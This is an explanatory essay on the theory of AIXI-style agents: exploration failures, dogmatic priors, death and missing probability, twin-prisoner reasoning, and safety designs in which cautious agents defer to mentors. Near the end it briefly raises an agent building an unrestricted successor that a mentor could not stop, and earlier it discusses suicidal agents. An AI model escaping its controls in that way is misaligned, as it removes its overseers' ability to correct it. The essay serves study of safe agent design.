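One possible prior treats all tables of rewards as equally likely. A table lists whether each lever would give a reward if pulled at each step. Eleven steps require 22 entries, so there are 4,194,304 possible tables. The agent's record fixes ten of the entries and leaves 4,096 tables. Lever A gives a reward at the eleventh step in 2,048 of these, and so does lever B. Both levers therefore have an expected reward of 1/2, the same as before the first pull, and this would still be true after a million wins on A. Since every policy has the same value, the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another.

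Another agent has a mixture of four simple environments:

- Every pull of either lever pays with probability 1/2. This has weight 1/2.
- Every pull of either lever pays. This has weight 1/16.
- Only A pays, and it always does. This has weight 1/32.
- Only B pays, and it always does. This has weight 1/32.

In units of 1/32,768, the weights are 16,384, 2,048, 1,024 and 1,024. Ten wins on A reduce the first weight to 16 and the last to zero, which leaves a total of 3,088. The probability of winning on A next is (8 + 2,048 + 1,024) / 3,088, or about 0.997. For B it is (8 + 2,048) / 3,088, or about 0.666.

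| Wins on A so far | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.636 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.929 | 0.643 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.666 |
| 20 | 0.999997 | 0.667 |

A policy's value under a mixture of environments is the average of its values in each environment, weighted by the environments' posterior probabilities. In each of these four environments, a lever's expected reward is constant, so the table gives both the probability that the next pull yields a reward and the value of pulling that lever forever.

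The agent now prefers A. As long as A keeps yielding reward, the agent has no reason to try B, because B is no better than A in any environment consistent with its past observations.

### Forecasts for actions the agent never takes

Dominance still holds when the agent acts, so AIXI's regret on its percepts against the true environment μ is at most K(μ) bits, whatever actions it takes. Leike also proves that, whatever policy the agent follows, ξ's estimate of the value of continuing with it converges to the true value with probability 1.

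This guarantee covers only the actions the agent takes. In the example, the agent's estimate of B's value approaches 2/3 because "every pull pays" started with twice the weight of "only A pays". Both environments predict every win on A, so a million more wins would leave that ratio unchanged. The estimate would be the same whether B always pays, making its correct value 1, or never pays, making it 0.

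That error is harmless here because A already pays the maximum. Suppose instead that A always pays 1/2 and that the agent considers only two environments possible, one in which B always pays 1 and one in which B never pays. The agent could learn which environment it is in by pulling B once.

Say the agent gives the first environment a probability of 0.05 and has a discount factor of 0.9. If it stays with A, its value is 0.5. If it tries B once and then uses the better lever, its value is

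0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.4775

So the agent pulls A. It learns nothing about B from this, so it makes the same choice at every later step. If B always gives a reward of 1, the agent loses half of the available reward at every step, even though all its forecasts about A are perfect.

The agent would try B if it gave the better environment a probability above 1/11. A more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.99, would try B at any probability above 1/101. A low weight on the true hypothesis only delays learning in sequence prediction, but in this example it prevents learning because the agent never collects the evidence that would raise the weight. Sterkenburg's argument that dominance makes universal priors reliable therefore does not extend to choosing actions.

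### Orseau's proof

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would eventually do well in every computable environment, at least on average. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) distinguishes two versions of this property. Both concern the agent's shortfall, the difference between the highest value possible from the current history and the value of the agent's own policy. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall tends to zero in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall over time tends to zero, so it can keep making mistakes forever as long as they become rare.

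In 2010, Laurent Orseau disproved the conjecture in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*. He showed that neither AIXI nor any other Bayesian agent whose prior is fixed in advance is even weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the main idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They find this surprising because people usually assume that a Bayesian agent strikes a principled balance between using what it knows and finding out more.

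Lattimore and Hutter show that the difficulty also affects agents that aren't Bayesian. Their proof about strong optimality also uses two levers. In the first environment, A always pays 1/2 and B pays nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent about to pull B three times in a row has a value of at most about 0.36, compared with 0.5 for staying with A. A strongly optimal agent must therefore stop pulling B three times in a row after some step T.

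The second environment is identical up to step T. After that, the first two pulls of B in a row still earn nothing, but the third earns 1, as does every later pull of B. Always pulling B is then worth 0.81. An agent that never pulls B three times in a row after step T receives the same rewards as in the first environment, so it never learns that B can earn 1. A program can contain the number T, so the second environment is computable too. No deterministic policy can be strongly optimal in both environments.

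They also prove that no computable policy is even weakly optimal, using a construction much like Putnam's. The environment runs the agent's own policy and gives a reward of 1 only for an action that the policy would not choose. The agent therefore receives no reward at any step, although a different action would have received the maximum each time.

Uncomputable agents can be weakly optimal for some ways of discounting, including discounting by a constant factor such as 0.9. Lattimore and Hutter's example resembles AIXI but explores more. No agent can be weakly optimal when the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)). An agent then places half its remaining weight on the next thousand steps at step 1,000, and on the next million at step 1,000,000. It must therefore explore for longer and longer periods to check what matters to it, and it loses too much reward by doing so.

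Orseau's result leaves open whether AIXI decides badly given its beliefs. In the example with the 0.05 probability, staying with A is the best decision given the agent's beliefs, and it would be right 95% of the time if those beliefs were well calibrated. Asymptotic optimality is also an odd standard in some cases. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) points out that an agent that destroys itself at the first step meets this standard, because no later action could earn anything. Still, AIXI lacks the guarantee that the universal prior provides for prediction. Its success depends on its prior weights, and experience may never correct the effect of bad ones.

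### Whether missing probability means death

As in sequence prediction, some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities of all possible next percepts can add up to less than one. How this shortfall is interpreted can change which action is best, although Leike and Hutter regard it mainly as a technical trick and think their results don't depend on its interpretation.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) treat the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. An agent that receives no percept has no new history to act on, so it takes no more actions. They prove that any policy's value is the same whether the agent dies or enters a state where it lives forever but always receives a reward of 0.

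This zero stays fixed when a designer changes the scale of the other rewards. Normally, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't affect an agent's choices, but Martin and colleagues show that here it does, even for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst outcome, and the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes them all negative, so death becomes the best outcome and the agent seeks it.

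Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match the chance of death. They suggest treating it as ignorance instead. On this view, a program that stops producing output has only stopped making predictions, so the agent considers every way of distributing the missing probability over possible futures and evaluates each policy by the worst of these.

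They describe a "perilous" environment for comparing the two readings. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/2; otherwise, the environment stops producing output. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ, so always taking action 1 has a total value of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

An agent that always takes action 2 receives its reward at step t with probability 2⁻ᵗ. If silence means death, the value of this policy is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …), or 2/3, so action 1 is better. If silence means ignorance, the agent is still guaranteed the lowest possible reward, 1, at every step. It gets an extra 1 at each step that the environment reaches without falling silent, so the value is 1 + (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …), or 4/3, and action 2 is better.

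A third option is Solomonoff's normalisation, which removes the missing probability. The table compares all three, and its last two columns show the effect of lowering every reward by 1.

| Treatment of missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Action 1, rewards lower by 1 | Action 2, rewards lower by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
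| Normalisation | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Lowering the rewards reverses the preference only under the death reading. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the death and ignorance readings agree whenever 0 is the lowest possible reward, as in the last two columns.

They concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and think a philosophically justified form of normalisation might be better. One technical advantage of the ignorance reading is that a program can approximate the resulting values from below for a wide class of goals. Under the death reading, this can fail if some rewards are negative.

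Their version of AIXI can also pursue goals other than reward. A utility function scores each complete history, and under the death reading it must also score histories that break off. The function has to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make little difference to the score. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent that does not discount the future can press a button once, at any step t, for a reward of 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that never presses the button gets nothing.

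If missing probability does mean death, AIXI becomes overconfident about its survival. Suppose the true environment kills the agent with probability 0.1 at every step, and the agent initially gives equal weight to this environment and to a safe one with otherwise identical percepts. Each step it survives multiplies the weight of the dangerous environment by 0.9 relative to the safe one. After ten steps, the agent gives the dangerous environment a probability of 26%, so it estimates a 2.6% chance of dying at the next step, although the true chance is 10%. Only its death could correct this estimate. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of this risk tends to zero as long as it survives, whatever the true risk.

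The estimate falls only for risks that the agent takes. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that could jump off a cliff but never does. Its safe steps are no evidence about the jump, just as wins on lever A were no evidence about whether "every pull pays" or "only A pays". So the agent may keep believing that jumping would kill it.

They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent that preferred death would destroy itself once it was capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous and that giving it a safe way to end itself would be difficult.

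### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI's mixture predicts percepts but treats actions as outside input. The agent therefore has no beliefs about what it will do, and its own program is not part of the world it models. This suits a program that plays chess but is less suitable when other agents try to predict what the agent will do.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues replace environments with "universes", which give probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent updates on both, so its own behaviour can be evidence about the world. Keeping only the percept forecasts of such a joint prior always gives an ordinary environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the reverse conversion is also possible in general, but apparently not among priors that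 a program can approximate from below.

The difference matters in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where two copies of the same agent each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. An agent will defect if it considers its twin's choice independent of its own. If the twin cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 1 + 4q, which is always more.

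Meulemans and colleagues' agent instead treats its own choice as evidence of what its twin will choose. If the twin makes the same choice with probability s, cooperating earns 3s on average and defecting earns 5 − 4s. Cooperating is better if s is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two exact copies in the same situation would always make the same choice, so they would both cooperate and earn 3 each.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, which here is cooperating. Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes. Its defenders can object that defecting would earn more whatever the other twin does, since one twin's choice does not cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues favour the evidential view for agents that are part of the world they predict.

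They also argue that a universal prior makes such agents expect others to resemble them. Two unrelated agents, each with a 1,000-bit program, add about 2,000 bits to the description of a universe. If the agents share a program, the description can be almost 1,000 bits shorter because it includes the program only once. The prior therefore gives far more weight to the universe with the shorter description.

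An agent's forecasts about others converge only if its mixture includes the universe it lives in. AIXI is not computable, so its mixture may not include a world that contains another AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues solve this with reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. The resulting hypothesis class includes all computable universes as well as universes that contain the agents themselves. The agents can then make consistent predictions about one another, even though each is predicting the others' predictions.

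Meulemans and colleagues prove that when the true universe is in the mixture, such agents converge to a state in which each agent's policy is close to the best response given its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about the results of choices that nobody makes. If both twins always defected, neither would observe what follows from cooperating, and their estimates of its value would still depend on their priors.

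## Universal priors that stop an agent from learning, and the remedies

If AIXI's prior underrates an action, the agent may never try it and so never discover the mistake. How serious this is depends on the reference machine. For prediction, the invariance theorem limits the effect of changing machines to a fixed number of bits. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee: they construct two universal machines on which it behaves very badly.

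### A machine that scrambles actions

The first machine produces the indifference prior. It is designed for an agent with a lifetime of m steps, which ignores all later rewards. Suppose the agent can pull lever A, coded as 0, or lever B, coded as 1. The machine treats the first m bits of its random input as a key, with one bit for each step. If the key bit is 0, the environment receives the agent's action unchanged. If the key bit is 1, it receives the other action. The rest of the input is a program p for an ordinary universal machine U:

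U′(key followed by p, actions) = U(p, actions XOR key)

Here XOR flips each action whose key bit is 1. The new machine is still universal, because a key of m zeros makes it behave exactly like U.

The prior averages over all 2ᵐ possible keys:

ξ′(percepts ‖ actions) = 2^(−m) × Σ ξ(percepts ‖ actions XOR key), summed over all keys

XORing the actions with every possible m-bit key produces every m-bit string exactly once. Different actions only change the order of the terms, so the sum stays the same. The agent therefore expects the same percepts whatever it does, and all policies are equally good.

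For the agent with four simple environments, scrambling makes "only A pays" and "only B pays" indistinguishable from "both levers pay half the time", because each pull reaches the paying lever with probability 1/2. After ten wins on A, the agent gives a win on the next pull a probability of about 0.996, whichever lever it chooses. Without scrambling, the probabilities were 0.997 for A and 0.666 for B. With scrambling, the agent learns to expect rewards but can't learn that its choice of lever affects them.

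The indifference prior is universal, unlike a prior that treats all tables of rewards as equally likely, so the forecasting guarantees still apply to it.

### A machine that punishes disobedience

The second machine produces the dogmatic prior, which can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy π. Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and add an environment ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν gives every percept the same probability as ξ does. After the first deviation, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. The new prior is

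ξ′ = (1/2) × ν + (ε/2) × ξ

where ε is a small positive number. This is still a universal mixture, because every environment in ξ keeps a positive weight.

Take ε = 0.01. After dividing by the total, ν has a weight of 1/1.01, or about 0.99, and ξ has the remaining 0.0099. Write v for the expected reward from following π, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Weight | Value of obeying π | Value of deviating |
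|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing environment ν | 0.9901 | v | 0 |
| Ordinary mixture ξ | 0.0099 | v | At most 1 |
| Both together | 1 | v | At most 0.0099 |

The agent obeys whenever v is above 0.01. Obeying never changes the weights, because ν and ξ give the same probability to everything the agent sees, so ν still has a weight of 0.99 after a million steps. A positive reward after a single deviation would refute ν, but the agent doesn't deviate because its expected reward is higher if it obeys.

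Suppose A always gives a reward of 1, B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.02, and π is the policy "always pull B". The agent keeps pulling B as long as it estimates B's value at more than 0.01. It loses an average of 0.98 reward per step, or about 980,000 over a million steps. The agent might try something else only if π seems almost worthless, because it then has little to lose by deviating.

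The same rigging would do little harm to a predictor. Since ξ′ gives every sequence at least 0.005 times the probability that ξ does, a predictor that uses ξ′ loses at most 7.64 bits more than one that uses ξ, however long it runs. This limit does not help the acting agent, because its false hypothesis is about actions it never takes.

An agent can do badly even at a prediction task if it treats its guesses as actions. Leike and Hutter consider an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each correct bit, with a dogmatic prior built around a policy that gets every third bit right. The agent earns an average of 1/3 per bit, less than the 1/2 it would get by guessing at random.

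Leike adds a third bad machine, aimed at AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI. AIXItl uses only programs that it can prove never overstate their own expected reward. Leike's machine also searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, and would output an impossibly high value if it found one. If the axioms are consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine behaves normally. But Kurt Gödel showed that these axioms cannot prove their own consistency, so AIXItl can never prove that any program meets its requirement and has no programs to choose from.

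### Intelligence scores and Pareto optimality

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by how well it achieves goals across many environments. Their score multiplies a policy's value in each environment by the environment's prior weight and adds the results:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν), summed over all environments ν

This score is the policy's value under the mixture, which AIXI maximises by definition. AIXI therefore gets the highest possible score if the score and the agent use the same prior.

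Leike and Hutter show how much depends on that condition. If π is one of the worst policies as scored on one machine, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior built around π will score almost as badly. AIXI can also score badly with its own prior unchanged if a different machine defines the score. Suppose the score gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment where the reward is 0 forever if the agent begins with AIXI's first action, and 1 forever if it begins with any other. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999. On a suitable machine, even a policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

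An agent can also score high without being able to learn. With a discount factor of 0.9, a finite table listing AIXI's action for every possible history in the first 44 steps would score within 0.01 of AIXI, because later rewards count for so little.

Another defence of AIXI is that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this criterion does not favour AIXI, though it sounds objective because it requires no weights.

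For example, "always pull A" is not better than "always pull B" in this sense, because in one environment a first pull of B earns 1 forever and a first pull of A earns 0 forever. The general proof takes a history after which two policies choose different actions. It then constructs an environment that reproduces this history and rewards only the action chosen by the supposedly worse policy. The environment only has to store one history and one action, so it is computable even if neither policy is.

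### Whether the machines are contrived

One could object that nobody would choose such machines, and Leike and Hutter agree that both are unnatural. The indifference machine has no programs of m bits or fewer, and someone has to choose it with the agent's lifetime in mind. The theorem no longer applies if the agent lives longer than m steps. The error bounds for prediction are similarly weak when there is little data.

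One could require short translators in both directions between the agent's machine and a trusted one. This would exclude the indifference machine for long lifetimes, because that machine needs an m-bit instruction to imitate the original machine. The dogmatic machine is harder to exclude, because with ε = 0.01 it needs only seven bits to imitate the original machine. The translator in the other direction must describe π, ε and the original machine, but it can also be short if π is simple. Leike and Hutter add that the requirement only moves the problem to choosing the trusted machine.

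Still, an ordinary machine would probably not produce a prior this dogmatic. A program that turns a normal environment into one that punishes deviations from π has to describe π. If that takes 20 extra bits, the punishing version has about a millionth of the normal version's weight. Other programs of similar length would punish following π.

This makes extreme dogma unlikely on a machine chosen without π in mind, but it does not guarantee that the agent explores enough. Orseau's proof that AIXI can stop exploring too early holds for every universal machine. In the example where lever A yields a reward of 1/2 and the agent gives lever B a 5% chance of always yielding 1, the agent never tries B, even though its prior contains no punishment for disobedience.

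### Agents that explore more

One remedy is to change how the agent uses its prior. Leike studies Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between options with unknown payoffs. The agent repeats three steps:

1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current posterior weights.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment until the remaining rewards have only a small share of the total weight.
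3. Update the weights on everything observed, and draw again.

The share in step 2 shrinks over time, so the agent explores for longer and longer periods. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a share of 1%, a round lasts 44 steps.

In the example with the 5% chance, a Thompson sampler draws the environment where B always gives a reward in one round out of 20 on average. After 14 rounds, it is more likely than not to have tried B. Thompson sampling also overcomes the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, because the agent draws an environment from the ordinary mixture about once in 101 rounds. If the best policy in that environment is to pull A, the first reward from A permanently rules out the punishing environment.

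Leike proves that the expected shortfall of Thompson sampling tends to zero in every environment of the class. His informal explanation divides the environments into three groups. The first group has best policies that are also nearly optimal in the true environment, so drawing one of these environments does no harm. The second group predicts more reward than the true environment can give, and the agent learns from receiving less than predicted. The third group predicts too little reward, and these environments lose weight when a draw from the first group earns more than they predicted. The proof itself uses a different method, because the agent can mistake bad luck for a bad environment when rewards are random. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the shortfall may fail to converge in an individual run.

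An optimistic agent explores more directly. Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter designed an agent that considers a finite set of environments and chooses the policy with the highest value in any one of them. In the lever example, it would pull B immediately, because B might always give a reward of 1. The agent then either gets that reward or learns that B does not always give it. According to Leike, optimism can also make an agent asymptotically optimal.

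A third approach rewards the agent for gaining information. Leike describes two kinds of knowledge-seeking agent, which differ in how they treat noise. An entropy-seeking agent prefers actions whose results it finds hard to predict, while an information-seeking agent prefers actions it expects to reduce its uncertainty about which environment it is in.

Suppose the lever example has a third lever, C, which the agent knows to be a fair coin. The result of pulling C has an entropy of 1 bit, while the result of first pulling B has only 0.29 bits, because the agent is already fairly sure that B will not pay. The entropy-seeking agent therefore keeps pulling C and learns nothing. The information-seeking agent expects 0.29 bits of information from B and none from C, so it pulls B once and learns whether it pays.

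Tor Lattimore combined information-seeking with AIXI in an agent called BayesExp. When the best available exploration is expected to yield more information than a threshold, which falls over time, BayesExp explores for a whole planning horizon. Otherwise it takes AIXI's action for one step. If the horizon grows slowly enough, the agent's average shortfall tends to zero in every computable environment, whichever universal machine defines the prior.

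### Mistakes that cannot be undone

These guarantees don't cover the harm that exploring can do. In a variant of the example, if B is the bad lever, pulling it breaks the machine and neither lever ever pays again. AIXI values staying with A at 0.5 and trying B at 0.05, so it sensibly stays with A. A Thompson sampler still has a 5% chance of trying B in each round, so it will eventually try it. If its beliefs are well calibrated, there is a 95% chance that this breaks the machine.

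Even then, the agent counts as asymptotically optimal, and so does an agent that destroys itself at the first step. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a 2021 proof that every asymptotically optimal agent must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

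No method of exploration can avoid this if all computable environments are possible. In one environment, pulling A first gives a reward of 1 forever and pulling B first gives 0 forever. In another, the rewards are reversed. The agent has to choose before it has any evidence, so it does badly in at least one of them.

The problem is less serious if the agent can always recover. Leike shows that in such environments, under some conditions on discounting, the total reward that an asymptotically optimal agent loses compared with the best policy grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step tends to zero. Thompson sampling therefore has this property too. But the agent cannot safely find out by experiment whether its environment allows recovery.

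### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

An agent that cannot explore safely by itself can learn from a mentor that already knows how to act. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives the agent such a mentor, which may be a human or a trusted policy. At any step, the agent can let the mentor choose the action.

When the agent acts for itself, it ranks its models of the environment by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds a fixed fraction β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models. This rule is almost the reverse of optimism, and it discourages the agent from trying anything new.

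To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws a random model of the environment and a random model of the mentor from its beliefs. It hands control to the mentor if the mentor's value under these models exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

The results require the agent's hypotheses to include both the true environment and the mentor's policy. The true rewards must also stay above some positive minimum, although the agent considers lower rewards possible. Cohen and Hutter then prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's. The probability of asking for help tends to zero.

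The agent can also surpass its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, even though heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, no matter how pessimistic it is.

Their safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Take an event E that a program can recognise from the history within set limits on time and memory. If μ is the true environment, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

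(1 − β) / (c × w(μ))

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment. The constant c compares μ with an environment μ_E, which is identical until E happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. It is the prior weight of μ_E divided by that of μ.

The proof uses the same mechanism as the dogmatic prior. Until E happens, μ and μ_E make the same predictions, so no observation can change the ratio of their weights. If β is high enough, μ_E stays among the models the agent considers. The worst-case value of causing E is then zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. The same argument covers every event within the limits, so the designers don't need to list the events they fear.

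The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If c and w(μ) are both 1/1,000, β must be at least 0.99999999 to keep the risk below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which would raise the weight of the true environment before the agent takes over. They do not offer a practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind, and their performance results do not show how long learning takes.

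### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen get a similar effect by widening the range of rewards the agent considers possible. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After the agent has long received rewards between 0 and 1, it sees little to gain from a new plan and much to lose.

The agent normally follows the best policy under a universal prior, as AIXI does. It hands control to a mentor whenever the highest value it expects falls to −1 or below. With L = 1,000, a 0.2% chance of receiving −1,000 forever is enough to trigger the handover, even if the agent would otherwise receive the maximum reward.

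New events raise this fear because the prior gives weight to programs that predict very low rewards after them. Suppose a short program can read the history and stop exactly when E first happens. Then another program, only slightly longer, can generate a normal environment until that moment and rewards of −L afterwards. Past observations cannot rule out this program, so it still has its share of the weight when E happens, and a large enough L makes the expected value very low.

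If K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises E, the agent's own policy never causes E before a mentor does, provided that

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

where C is a constant that does not depend on E. Unlike the bound for the pessimistic agent, this guarantee has no probability of failure and does not depend on the complexity of the true environment. It gradually weakens as E is repeated, since an event that has happened many times no longer marks a new situation.

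The agent also lets a mentor act for periods that start at random, so that it can learn from strategies it would not have tried. It starts a period at step t with probability t^(−1/3), and the periods slowly grow longer. With a discount factor of 0.9, these periods take up about 19% of steps around the millionth step and about 0.5% around the trillionth. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), where T is the number of steps so far. This bound gives a rate of learning, which the earlier design lacked, and it applies to several mentors at once.

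They also prove that the expected number of times the agent hands over out of caution is at most

L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w(μ))

where γ is the discount factor. This is finite, but it grows in proportion to L, while the L required for safety doubles with every bit of K(E). Even for an event that a 30-bit program can recognise, L must be at least about a billion, ignoring C. If γ is 0.9 and the true environment has a weight of 2^(−1,000), the limit is then over seven trillion handovers. The real number could be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments will have to show whether the agent can be both safe and useful on real tasks.

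The design prevents good novelties as well as bad ones. If a simple program can recognise some achievement that no mentor can reach, the agent will not reach it either. The mentors must also avoid disaster in whatever situation the agent or another mentor leaves them, which is harder than acting safely from the start. And the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor could be unable to stop.

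Both designs use the same fear that traps an agent with a dogmatic prior, which follows an arbitrary policy because it expects to lose everything if it deviates. Here, the fear makes agents avoid doing what their mentors have never done. Their caution is therefore only as good as the mentors' judgement, and an agent can't establish in advance, from its prior or its own experience, that its mentors deserve trust.
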